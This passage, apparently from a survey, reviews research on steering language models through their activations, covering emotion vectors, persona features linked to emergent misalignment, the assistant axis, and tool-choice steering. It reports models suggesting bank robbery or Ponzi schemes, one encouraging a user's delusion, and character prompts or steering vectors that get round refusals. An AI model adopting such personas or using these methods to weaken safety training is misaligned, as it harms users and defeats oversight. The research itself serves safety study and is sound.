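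The evidence supports them on one point: the vectors are local, so the activations contain no sustained emotional state. Their claim that nothing like a narrowing of attention occurs is less secure. A transformer performs the same sequence of operations every time, but its attention heads can attend to different words when the activations change. Researchers could measure whether adding "afraid" concentrates attention on threats. None of this affects the steering results, because a representation of what "desperate" means can still change what a model does.

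### Small models

Steering with emotions works less predictably in small models. Jeong tested nine models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. A separate program that classifies emotions in text detected the intended change in 37 of 40 cases, but some models' writing became incoherent. In one version of Llama-3.2 3B, a tenfold increase in steering strength raised perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is, from 15 to 1,870. Jeong measured the tone of the text, not the models' decisions.

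Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, studied decisions. They made vectors for six emotions from descriptions of real events and added them while models played games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Trust Game. They measured how far the answers moved and how far they moved in the direction that psychology predicts for people:

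drift = average of |y′ − y| / R

aligned drift = average of d(y′ − y) / R

Here y is the model's normal answer, y′ is its answer under steering and R is the range of possible answers. The sign d is +1 if the emotion should raise a person's answer, −1 if it should lower it and 0 if there is no clear prediction. Suppose "joy" should make people invest more, and steering raises one investment by 20% of the range and lowers another by the same amount. The drift is 0.2, but the aligned drift is 0.

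The emotion vectors moved the answers about as much as random vectors did. When the models reasoned step by step, the average drift was slightly larger with random vectors in all 23 models. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, it was 0.376 with emotion vectors and 0.384 with random vectors. The aligned drift in that model was 0.061 with emotion vectors and 0.008 with random vectors, so the emotions did have some effect of their own. In Gemma-3-4B, the aligned drift was zero with both. Most of what looks like emotional decision-making in these models may therefore be a general response to disturbance.

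Lin and colleagues' results don't contradict the Claude study, where different emotions had opposite effects. The two studies used very different methods and models of very different sizes.

### Characters that training brings out

A character shapes a whole conversation, unlike an emotion, which can pass in a few sentences. Evidence that characters affect conduct comes from emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated areas. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025, when they trained GPT-4o to write code with security holes and it began to give malicious answers to questions that weren't about code.

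*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) investigates the cause of this effect and reproduces it by training models on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money with suggestions such as robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

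They compared sparse autoencoder features before and after training, in four steps:

1. Run both versions of the model on 44 prompts that might elicit misconduct.
2. Pick the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose average activation increased most.
3. Add each feature's direction to the original model and see which ones cause misconduct.
4. Subtract those directions from the badly trained models and see whether the misconduct stops.

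The researchers selected ten features and called the strongest the "toxic persona" feature. It was most active on speech by morally questionable characters and on prompts that try to bypass a model's safety training by giving it a character to play. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it suppressed misbehavior in the badly trained versions. Several of the other features concerned sarcasm.

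Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text. Further training on bad advice then strengthens the characters who would give such advice, along with their other habits. Reinforcement learning that only rewarded wrong answers had the same effect. This result fits the idea that the character was already in the model, because a score carries far less information than thousands of written examples. The phrase "bad boy persona" appeared in the written reasoning of some of the reasoning models trained this way.

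The features didn't all cause the same misconduct. The toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while a sarcasm feature did produce factual errors. The toxic persona feature could also be used as an early warning. Its activation rose substantially when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the models still passed the misconduct test. The models began to fail when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad.

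Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the analysis on four open models. They trained each on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, then sampled 240 answers to open-ended questions. The table shows the share of misaligned answers after this training, and the highest share they got by instead adding one feature to a well-behaved model while keeping incoherent answers to at most 10%.

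| Model | After training on bad advice | After adding one feature |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 25–35% | 62% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 17–28% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23–27% | 25% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 21–27% | 16% |

Gemma 3's strongest feature normally activates on requests for an "uncensored" or "evil" assistant. When this feature was steered, the model called itself a harmful assistant and proposed cruel plans. These are the best results from many features and strengths, and only about a fifth of the 126 features Vetter and colleagues selected had a clear effect. Random features from the same pool almost never did. In the three models where the researchers tested random features, the best rates for those features averaged 0.2% or less, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the selected features.

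Steering could also undo the damage. Subtracting one Gemma 2 feature reduced misaligned answers to about 1%. In the Llama model trained on medical advice, adding a feature for statements about the assistant's role, which the bad training had suppressed, reduced them from 23% to 2%. But the features that were best at causing misconduct weren't reliably good at stopping it. The strongest ones in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to stop it across the three kinds of training. A feature that can cause a behaviour is therefore not necessarily what causes it in a particular model.

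Vetter and colleagues also traced the features to web pages about villains, domination and manipulation. Training directly on these pages produced little misconduct, except in models that also became incoherent. Training Gemma 3 on questions and answers that another model wrote from the same material raised its misconduct rate to 10%. One of their interpretations is that training on bad advice connects an existing character to the assistant's role. If so, it resembles the training that connected OLMo's representation of valence to its choices.

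### The assistant axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the helpful assistant, the default character of chat models, in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer the same 240 questions in 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost and a bard, and computed an average activation for each role. The roles differed mainly in how similar they were to the ordinary assistant. They defined the assistant axis, v, as the average activation for the ordinary assistant minus the average for the roles, using only answers in which the model was fully in character.

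Steering away from the assistant made the models more likely to take on the identity of the character they were playing. When Qwen was told to act as a debugger and asked its name, it normally said it was Qwen, a language model, but with steering it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose. Steering towards the assistant made the models more resistant to prompts that assign a harmful character. Without steering, the models gave harmful answers to such prompts 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the researchers asked the same questions without assigning a character.

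The models also drifted along the axis in ordinary conversation. They stayed close to the assistant persona when they helped with code or writing, but moved away from it when simulated users described emotional problems or pressed them about whether they were conscious. In one case, Qwen encouraged a user's delusion of having awakened it, even after the user said relatives were worried.

To limit drift, Lu and colleagues used activation capping, which intervenes only when the activation h falls below a threshold τ along the axis:

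h′ = h − v × min(v·h − τ, 0)

Here v has length 1. If τ is 3 and the activation measures 5 along the axis, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If it measures 1, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and brings the measurement up to 3. The researchers applied the formula at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. This cut harmful answers to the character prompts by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

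That still leaves many harmful answers, since a 60% cut from rates of 65% to 89% gives 26% to 35%. The researchers also chose the layers and threshold that did best on these measures, so the reduction may be smaller on new prompts. In Qwen's conversation about awakening, however, capping made the model respond cautiously and stop encouraging the delusion.

Later work qualifies the picture of one stable character. In an experiment in *Where is the Mind?* (2026), researchers capped Qwen only while it was writing. Its position on the axis while it read the user's messages hardly changed, which suggests that the axis represents the user at those points and, like the emotion vectors, describes whoever is speaking. *ContextEcho* (2026) reports substantial drift in some of 23 leading models during long programming sessions, so coding doesn't always keep a model in character. *Many Are My Names*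 (2026) uses a similar axis only as a measuring scale, without assuming it is the one true direction for the assistant.

Changing a model's character comes closer to changing its motivations than changing an emotion does. The preference vector seemed to mean "good by the current character's standards", so a different character would have different standards, which would change many choices at once. But moving a model away from the assistant character doesn't determine its new standards. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant character, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

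## Features that can be read but not used to steer

The emotion and character vectors changed what models did, but many features that researchers can read just as well have little or no effect when added. Gilg and colleagues' preference vector in Qwen is one example.

### Beliefs and moves in a grid world

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, as it moves around a small grid drawn in text. The model has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square. At each step it sees the whole grid, writes out its reasoning and picks one of four directions.

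The researchers wanted to know whether bad moves come from mistaken beliefs or from a failure to act on correct ones. They used probes to estimate how likely the model thought each possible situation was. They also fitted a value to each situation, so that the values predicted the model's moves as well as possible. Let Q(a) be the average value of where move a leads, given the decoded beliefs. The belief–action gap for a chosen move a is

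R = max Q(a′) − Q(a)

where the maximum is over all four moves. In the paper's worked example, going right has an average value of 2.47 and going up has 3.95, so an agent that goes right has a gap of 1.48.

Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to answer immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned. But its beliefs were harder to read after reasoning. In situations held out from training, the probe placed the agent within one square of its true position 95.5% of the time before reasoning and 60.8% afterwards. The gap is a rough measure, since the fitted values predicted 45.2% of the model's moves after reasoning. But in three cases, the model chose a direction that was blocked by a wall, even though it correctly reported the wall when asked.

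Okcu and colleagues then tried to control the moves. They worked with the activations at the last 12 tokens of the reasoning so far, where they could read the model's decisiveness:

D = 1 − H / log 4

H is the entropy of the probabilities of the four moves, so D is 0 when all four are equally likely and 1 when the model is certain. A nonlinear probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.77 with D, compared with 0.64 for a baseline that used the length of the reasoning. The table shows how often various edits produced the intended move.

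| Edit | Switched to the intended move |
|---|---|
| Adding a steering vector for that move | 3.6% |
| Adding a random vector of the same length | 3.6% |
| Replacing a few dimensions of the 12-token state | 0% |
| Replacing the whole 12-token state | 20.8% |
| Adding a sentence that recommends the move | 62.5% to 100% |

The added sentence claimed that, on a second look at the grid, the model's second choice was correct. It always worked when the model gave its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time when that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases.

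The contrast between reading and steering is less stark than it looks, because a probe can read decisiveness very well without finding anything that would select a move. Decisiveness doesn't depend on which move the model favours. If one move has a probability of 0.97 and each other move has 0.01, decisiveness (D) is 0.88 whether the favoured move is "left" or "right". Okcu and colleagues also had no steering vector that was known to work on this model, so the edit may have failed because of the method. They caution that a failed edit doesn't show that the model ignores the information.

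The success of the text edits suggests another explanation. By the time the model chooses a move, it can attend to hundreds of tokens of reasoning it has already written. An edit to 12 tokens at one layer leaves the rest of that text in place, much as the edited OpenVLA robot could still read its original instruction. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with reasoning from a different decision, the model gave the move from that decision an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the move it had made in its actual situation.

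### A decodable map and plan

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is an earlier study of whether the same model really pursues the goal square. The model's moves got worse as the grids became larger and more maze-like, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. One would expect these results from an agent that tries to reach the square and sometimes fails.

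Probes recovered an approximate map of the grid from the activations. A nonlinear probe correctly identified the contents of about 70% of squares, and its estimates of the agent's and the goal's positions were off by less than two squares on average. On 11×11 grids, its accuracy was about 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe, so editing this map along a single direction may work poorly. Another decoder predicted the model's next move correctly 66.5% of the time after reasoning. Before reasoning, it predicted the next five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing.

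The decoded map also helps explain the model's mistakes. On average, 57.9% of its suboptimal moves would have been optimal if the map had been accurate. Many mistakes therefore seem to come from errors in the model's internal map, although an imprecise decoded map could make some bad moves look sensible by chance.

One error looks more like a competing motivation. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, making the key useless, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards it. They suspect that the model had learned from its training text that keys bring progress in games. This error is a natural place to look for the kind of context-triggered influence that shard theory describes, but they didn't search for a feature behind it.

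To test whether the map causes the moves, researchers patched in activations from a version of the grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else and a different move was best. Patching one layer at a time never changed the move in 456 attempts. Patching all layers at once always changed it, but only at the tokens that describe the grid or at the last token before the answer.

The all-layer result is weak evidence of where the model stores the goal. Replacing every layer at the grid's tokens is almost the same as showing the model a different grid, and replacing every layer at the last token copies the other run's answer along with whatever produced it. The single-layer edits may have failed because the model reads the grid at many layers, so the unedited layers still supply the original information.

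### Steering works well for tool choice

A language-model agent often acts by calling a tool, such as a program that checks the weather or sends an email. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed which tool a model called by adding a simple vector to its activations. To compute the vector, they averaged the last-token activations over two or three requests for each of two tools, then took the difference between the two averages. Adding 0.7 times this difference to the activations for a new request made eight models call the intended tool in 56% to 78% of 210 pairs of tools. Random vectors of the same length succeeded in at most three of the 210 pairs.

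The researchers made this edit at the last layer, where it can only change the first token of the tool's name. As a result, the models never switched between the four tools, out of 15, whose names started with "get", such as get_weather and get_news. The vector made "get" more likely, but the model would have written "get" anyway, and it then completed the name of the tool the user had asked for.

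At the last layer, the vector does little more than promote a word, but in the middle layers it seems to influence a choice that the model hasn't finished making. Wu and colleagues removed the part of the vector that directly raises the scores of the tool names, then rescaled the rest to the vector's original length. This eliminated nearly all the switches at the last layer, but 92% to 100% of them remained at the best middle layers of three models.

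This task was easier than the grid world because the prompt listed every tool by name, the model hadn't written any reasoning that pointed to a particular tool, and it was about to write the tool's name. Steering was less reliable with real tools in stored conversations, where it switched 31% to 43% of calls. Attempts to control what the model passed to a tool failed, and Wu and colleagues haven't tested steering in an agent that is working through a task. *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026) goes further in that direction by using one vector to set how often a model calls tools at all and confirming the effect on the cost and accuracy of whole tasks.

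Getting a model to abandon a wrong choice is easier than getting it to make the right one. In *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, Li and Li (2026) steered models that could call a tool, ask for clarification, answer directly or decline. Qwen3-8B had called a tool in 87 cases where it should have declined. Steering stopped the call in 52 of these, but the model then declined in only 38 and chose another wrong action in the other 14. The steering vector still outperformed all 59 random vectors they tried. Li and Li also found that their probes were about equally accurate across the middle layers, while steering was much less effective in some of those layers than in others. A probe's accuracy at a layer therefore doesn't reliably predict how well steering will work there.

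### Other cases of reading without control

In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) studied medical questions that a model usually gets right but sometimes gets wrong after a long chain of reasoning. A probe could distinguish these errors from others with 71.6% accuracy. Liu tried 29 ways of steering Llama-3.1-8B away from these errors on 1,273 questions, and none made a real difference. The same code did change how often the model refused requests, so a programming error is unlikely.

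Liu attributes this to heavy overlap between the vector for these errors and computation the model needs. About 88% of the vector coincided with a general difference between right and wrong answers, and removing the decodable information lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, while removing random directions did no harm. The probe was also weak, since always guessing the more common kind of error would have been right 66.7% of the time. Even a perfect vector for "this answer is going wrong" wouldn't specify the right answer.

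*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports a similar failure in a model that screens patients' messages for medical hazards. The best edit to its hazard concepts corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards but disrupted 25 of 47 correct detections. Editing random concepts did about as well.

A representation can also seem useless because researchers tested it in only one way. In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) made vectors for six kinds of self-monitoring, including whether the model is being tested and how expert its audience is. In Qwen3-235B, a probe always distinguished requests for an explanation aimed at a PhD researcher from requests for one aimed at a five-year-old. Adding the audience vector on its own barely changed the model's writing, so Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents its audience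 without using that representation.

Their other results make this doubtful. The prompts changed the model's writing a great deal, so it must use information about the audience somehow. When the researchers added all six vectors together, the audience score rose by 0.85, the largest change in any of their models, though they tested this on only 16 questions. The single vector may have been too weak or in the wrong layer.

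In Walsh and Barkett's gambling experiment, a vector for whether a gain or loss had been realized didn't control Gemma's bets. When they asked Gemma to label the same scenarios, however, steering with the vector raised the share it called "realized" from 14.0% to 19.8%, and steering the other way lowered it to 12.0%. The test was flawed because some prompts contained the instructions twice. If the result holds, the vector slightly influences how Gemma describes a situation but doesn't reliably influence how it acts.

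### Why reading and steering come apart

Sadeghi and Becker found a consistent gap between the best direction for reading a concept and the best one for steering it. For truthfulness and sentiment, the steering direction was closer to a plain difference of means in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. The angle between the two directions depends on the concept. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) found an angle of nearly 0° for the format of an answer, but about 83° for hallucination. At 83°, a push along one direction moves the activations only 12% as far along the other.

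The best layer for reading a feature can also differ from the best layer for steering with it. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) found that probes worked best at layer 27 and steering worked best at layer 20 in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that handles text, sound and images.

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain such differences with a short derivation. They mark each token i in the model's vocabulary with rᵢ = 1 if it expresses the concept and rᵢ = 0 if it doesn't. For refusal, the marked tokens might include "cannot" and "won't". If the model gives token i a probability of pᵢ, the total probability of the concept is

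P = Σ rᵢpᵢ

Adding a vector v to the activations changes the score, or logit, of each token by some amount uᵢ. For a small push,

u = Jv

where the matrix J records how sensitive each logit is to each activation in the current context. The model turns logits into probabilities that sum to 1, so a token becomes more likely only if its logit rises by more than the average:

Δpᵢ ≈ pᵢ(uᵢ − ū)

Here ū is the average change in the logits, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. Adding this up over the marked tokens gives

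ΔP ≈ Σ rᵢpᵢ(uᵢ − ū)

The right-hand side is the covariance of r and u, again weighted by probability. Any covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation, so

ΔP ≈ σ(u) × σ(r) × Corr(r, u)

Shafran and Geva call σ(u) capacity. It measures how much the push changes the logits relative to one another, and it is near zero if later layers do not respond to the push. Responsiveness, σ(r), equals √(P(1 − P)). It is highest when P, the concept's probability, is one half, and low when the concept is very unlikely or already almost certain. Alignment, Corr(r, u), runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the push raises the logits of the marked tokens rather than others.

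Suppose an agent in a maze gives "left" a probability of 0.5, "right" 0.3 and "up" 0.2, and a researcher wants it to go right. The table shows three possible pushes.

| Change in the logits of left, right and up | Capacity | Responsiveness | Alignment | Change in the probability of "right" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 1 | +0.21 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0.46 | undefined | 0 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.78 | 0.46 | −0.25 | −0.09 |

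Raising every logit equally doesn't change the agent's action probabilities. The last push has the most capacity and raises the logit of "right", but it raises the logit of "left" more, so the agent becomes less likely to go right.

### How much a small push can do

The starting probability makes a big difference. If a push raises one token's logit by 1 and leaves the others alone, u and r are identical. Alignment is then 1, capacity and responsiveness are both √(p(1 − p)), and the token's probability rises by about

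p(1 − p)

The formula gives an increase of 0.0099 for a token that starts at a probability of 0.01, and 0.21 for one that starts at 0.3. It is exact only for very small pushes. The true increases are about 0.017 and 0.24, so the gap between the two tokens is still large.

Shafran and Geva measured the three factors for 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Capacity was concentrated in a few directions. The effective number of directions would equal the number of dimensions in the residual stream if the output were equally sensitive to all of them. Its median was between 23 and 47, depending on the model, or about 1% of the dimensions. These directions also changed with the context. A difference of means had 26% more capacity than a linear probe, which fits Sadeghi and Becker's finding that the difference of means is closer to the best steering direction.

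As long as the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the probability steering added went to tokens that already ranked in the top 2.5% by probability. Random vectors showed the same pattern, so this limit seems to come mostly from the context. The limit is fairly loose, because Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and its top 2.5% contains about 3,200, including many that the model would almost never write.

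Alignment varied widely between contexts. When Shafran and Geva took the direction that best promoted a concept in one context and used it in another, its alignment was at most 40% of that of the second context's own best direction. The position of an edit within the prompt also matters, because alignment varies there too. One prompt stated that box A is blue and box B is green, then asked for the colour of box A. Adding a vector for "green" at the word "green" had an alignment of 0.88 and promoted the answer "green" 3.2 times as much as adding it at the end of the prompt, where its alignment was 0.14.

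To see how capacity, responsiveness and alignment combine, the researchers steered models on 16,000 passages of web text and compared cases where each factor was high or low. With the other two factors high, low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%. With low alignment, steering could make the concept less likely. This explains how a vector can work well in a researcher's test prompts and fail or backfire elsewhere.

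They also used the theory to build better steering vectors, called causal probes. These are linear probes restricted during training to the directions with the highest average capacity across many examples. On a score that combined expressing the concept with staying fluent, causal probes beat ordinary ones by a median of 17% in Llama, 23% in Mistral, 57% in Qwen and 118% in Gemma. Their accuracy at detecting concepts fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Much of what an ordinary probe uses for reading must therefore be of little use for steering. In many cases, however, causal probes did no better than a difference of means, which is simpler to compute.

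Nobody has measured the three factors in the grid-world experiments. A rival move with a probability of 0.02 would have low responsiveness, which could explain why even the added sentence worked less often when the model was confident. It wouldn't explain why the steering vector did no better than a random one, since responsiveness is the same for both. This suggests a problem with the vector's capacity or alignment.

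### What this means for editing a goal

A goal unrelated to the current context may be very hard to promote with a small push. Suppose an editor wants a coding assistant to care about saving energy. While the assistant is writing an ordinary function, words about energy might have a total probability of 0.0001 at each token. Raising their logits by 1 would add less than 0.0002 to that probability. Bringing it to one half would take an increase of about 9.2, and a change that large could spoil the rest of the text.

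Small increases can still add up over a long task. If the assistant has a 0.0001 chance of mentioning energy at each of 1,000 tokens, independently each time, it has about a 10% chance of mentioning it at some point. The same small push raises this to about 24%. Once the assistant has mentioned energy, the subject is part of the context, and further words about it are much easier to promote. An editor might therefore have more success adding the vector when the goal is already relevant, such as when the assistant is comparing two designs.

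The argument's larger limit is that it concerns words. Shafran and Geva mostly measured effects over fewer than ten tokens, and they scored passages of up to 50 tokens. As with the wedding vector, talking about something isn't the same as planning for it. A model can also pursue a goal for hours without mentioning it, since an agent whose goal is to get tea may need to write "open the door".

The formula could in principle apply to goals if researchers marked the tokens for actions that serve the goal instead of words about it. In the example with two rooms, the marked token would be "A" when the tea is probably in room A and "B" after someone swaps the drinks. A vector that simply promotes "A" would have positive alignment before the swap and negative alignment after it. A vector that changed what the agent values could have positive alignment both times, because the matrix J depends on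 the context, so the layers after the edit could turn the same vector into a different action. Researchers could check directly whether a vector's alignment with useful actions stays positive as they change which actions are useful.

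## How reliable steering is and what else it changes

Alignment changes with context, so a vector that raises the right logits on average can still lower them on particular prompts. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how often this happens, using 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. For each behaviour, Braun computed a difference of means from 250 questions and used it to steer Llama 2 7B on 500 others. On average, the vectors raised the logit of the intended answer relative to the other one, but they lowered it on about a third of the questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

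### Predicting which vectors will work

One way to predict this is to check whether the examples used to compute a vector agree. Suppose the activations for the two answers differ by (3, 0) on one question and by (−1, 0) on another. The average difference is (1, 0), which has the same direction as the first difference but is opposite to the second. Braun measured agreement as the average cosine similarity between the vector and the individual differences. It is 0 in this example, and it would be 1 if all the differences pointed the same way. Steering had larger effects and fewer reversals for behaviours with higher agreement.

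Changing the training prompts didn't solve the problem. Braun tried seven kinds, some with instructions or examples that encouraged the behaviour. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions but performed about equally well, and each one moved the model away from the intended behaviour on at least 29% of questions. Braun concluded that a straight line is a poor approximation to how the model represents many of these behaviours.

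Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested several predictors on six newer models and 38 datasets. The best was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖² / (S₁ + S₀)

μ₁ and μ₀ are the mean activations with and without the behaviour, and S₁ and S₀ are the variances within the two sets, summed over all dimensions. In the earlier example with four answers, the honesty vector is (1, 1), so the numerator is 2. The difference between long and short answers gives each set a variance of 5, so the ratio is 0.2. The ratio would be higher if the answers were more similar in length.

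The ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with how strongly the model responded to steering, and agreement between examples correlated nearly as strongly. To find out why, Bhattarai and Alhanai made artificial activations in which they knew the true direction of the behaviour. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the computed vector matched that direction. A low ratio may therefore mean that the vector also captures something other than the behaviour. All the tests on real models used multiple-choice questions, so the ratio may predict the response to steering less well for longer text.

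*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) uses a different predictor of steering success, which also helps choose the layer to steer. The predictor is how often the top token is already the right answer when the model's final output step is applied to an earlier layer's activations. Across 24 concepts, the highest accuracy at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the effect of steering, depending on the model. In Llama 8B, this accuracy was 0.70 for continents, and steering raised the probability of the target answer by 0.77. For concepts related to odd and even numbers, the accuracy was below 0.05, and steering typically changed the probability by less than 0.01.

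However, this measure gives higher scores to concepts that are about to become output words. It also gives higher scores to late layers, where vectors for choosing a tool did little more than make the first token of the tool's name more likely. A goal that affects behaviour through planning could score badly and still be a good target for an edit.

### Why strong steering spoils the text

Increasing the steering strength to compensate for a weak effect soon damages the text. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, steered Qwen3.5-27B at several strengths and had another model rate the coherence of its answers out of 100. The average rating was 94 at a strength of 1 and 4 at a strength of 5.

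Part of the explanation is that the disturbance grows faster than the intended effect. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, give approximations for small pushes that amount to

intended effect ≈ c(v·g)

disturbance ≈ ½c²(vᵀFv)

where c is the strength and g is the direction in which the intended score rises fastest. The disturbance is the KL divergence, a measure of how much steering changes the model's token probabilities on unrelated text, and the matrix F records how sensitive those probabilities are to the activations. Doubling the strength doubles the intended effect but quadruples the disturbance.

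The effect of steering also depends on the shape of the model's representations. A network's later layers learned to process naturally occurring activations, which often lie on a curve or a curved surface. Pushing activations in a straight line can move them off it. Suppose the seven weekdays are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, and a researcher steers from Monday to Thursday. Halfway along the straight line, the activations are only 0.22 from the centre and not close to any day. Doubling the full push to get a stronger effect puts the activations 2.9 from the centre, almost three times as far out as any weekday.

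Wurgaft and colleagues, whose straight-line steering made a model's predictions jump between days, compared it with steering along the curve. They averaged the activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. The two kinds of steering are

straight: h(t) = (1 − t)h₀ + th₁

curved: h(t) = s((1 − t)u₀ + tu₁)

where t runs from 0 to 1, h₀ and h₁ are the activations at the start and end, and u₀ and u₁ are the positions of these points along the curve. The function s turns a position back into activations. On the weekday circle, u would be an angle, and the path from Monday to Thursday would pass through Tuesday and Wednesday.

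Wurgaft and colleagues tried both straight and curved steering on weekdays, months, letters and ages. On average, straight steering left the model's predictions 2.8 times as far from its natural ones as curved steering did. Near the middle of some straight paths, unrelated tokens became more likely than any single correct option. The researchers also started with a natural sequence of predictions and searched for activations that would produce it. The paths they found followed the fitted curve more closely than straight lines did.

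This is good evidence that curvature causes some of the failures of straight steering, but all these concepts have a known order and the experiments measured only the next token. Nobody knows whether honesty has a corresponding curve, or what it would look like. Someone who wants to give a model a goal it never pursues in normal use may also have no natural activations to fit a curve to.

### Side effects on other behaviours

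Even a vector that leaves the text fluent usually changes more than the intended behaviour. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured these changes for 67 behaviours in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They made a vector for each behaviour and kept the 47 to 52 per model that worked. They steered with each of these at five strengths on 96 prompts, including requests for code, emotional support and borderline-harmful information. Another model scored every reply from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. This produced a matrix for each model, with a row for every steered behaviour and a column for every measured one.

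Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of vectors and behaviours showed a significant effect, so a typical vector changed 22 to 33 other behaviours. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of strengths, compared with about 0.007 for random vectors. About 64% of the variation in each matrix of effects came from a single pattern, in which steering made replies more elaborate or terser. Reply length explained at most 19% of the effects.

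Successfully changing a model's goal would also alter many of its behaviours. An agent that wants tea, for example, has to look for the key if the tea is in a locked room. But those changes would depend on what the goal required in each situation, unlike a change that makes replies more elaborate across the board.

The effects were often asymmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had opposite signs like this.

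Steering behaviour A can affect B differently from how steering B affects A, because the direction that changes a behaviour differs from the direction that detects it. Suppose the steering vectors for A and B are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the probes that detect them are (1, −1) and (1, 1). Each vector raises its own behaviour's score by 1. The vector for A also raises B's score by 1, but the vector for B lowers A's score by 1. The cosine similarity of the steering vectors is 0, which predicts neither effect. No measure of similarity between them could predict both effects, because it would give the same value whichever behaviour was steered. In the experiments, such measures explained at most 23% of the variation. Vectors with low similarity to a model's refusal vector could also still affect its refusals.

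Ong and colleagues forecast the side effects without steering the model:

predicted effect = (Wv)·r

Here v is the steering vector and r is a probe for the other behaviour at a later layer. The matrix W predicts how a change at the steered layer will appear at the probe's layer. Fitting W and the probes took about 1,300 to 2,000 ordinary replies per model, whereas measuring a full matrix took about 128,000 steered replies.

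Among the 10% of effects it predicted to be largest, the method got the sign right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. Its ranking of the effects was much less accurate, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.39. Two measurements of the same effects on different prompts had a correlation of 0.79 to 0.91. The method can therefore suggest which side effects to check first, but a developer would still have to measure them.

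### Steering that weakens safety training

Steering can make a model less safe even when the intended change looks harmless. Cao and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Chen Xiong and colleagues, who steered models to refuse fewer innocent requests or to answer in a structured format such as JSON. Both changes made it easier for users to get around the models' safety training. In 2025, Korznikov and colleagues found that even steering with random vectors could weaken refusals.

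Cao and colleagues asked whether steering can reproduce the emergent misalignment that other researchers had caused by fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on code with security holes, then ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same 6,000 programming requests. They used the average difference between the two models' activations as the steering vector and added it to the original model at a strength of 3. They then tested the models on two collections of harmful requests and counted the answers that were harmful and coherent.

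| Model | StrongREJECT | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned on insecure code | 19.8% | 28.7% |
| Original with steering | 23.3% | 35.3% |

Steering also produced more harmful answers than fine-tuning in the five other models tested. A strength of 3 pushes the activations three times as far as fine-tuning moved them on average, which makes this difference less surprising. In a separate test, 0.3% of answers were both harmful and coherent at a strength of 1. That rate rose to 37.4% at 2.5, then fell to zero at 5. Almost nothing the model wrote at 5 was coherent, so the zero alone doesn't show that the model had become safe.

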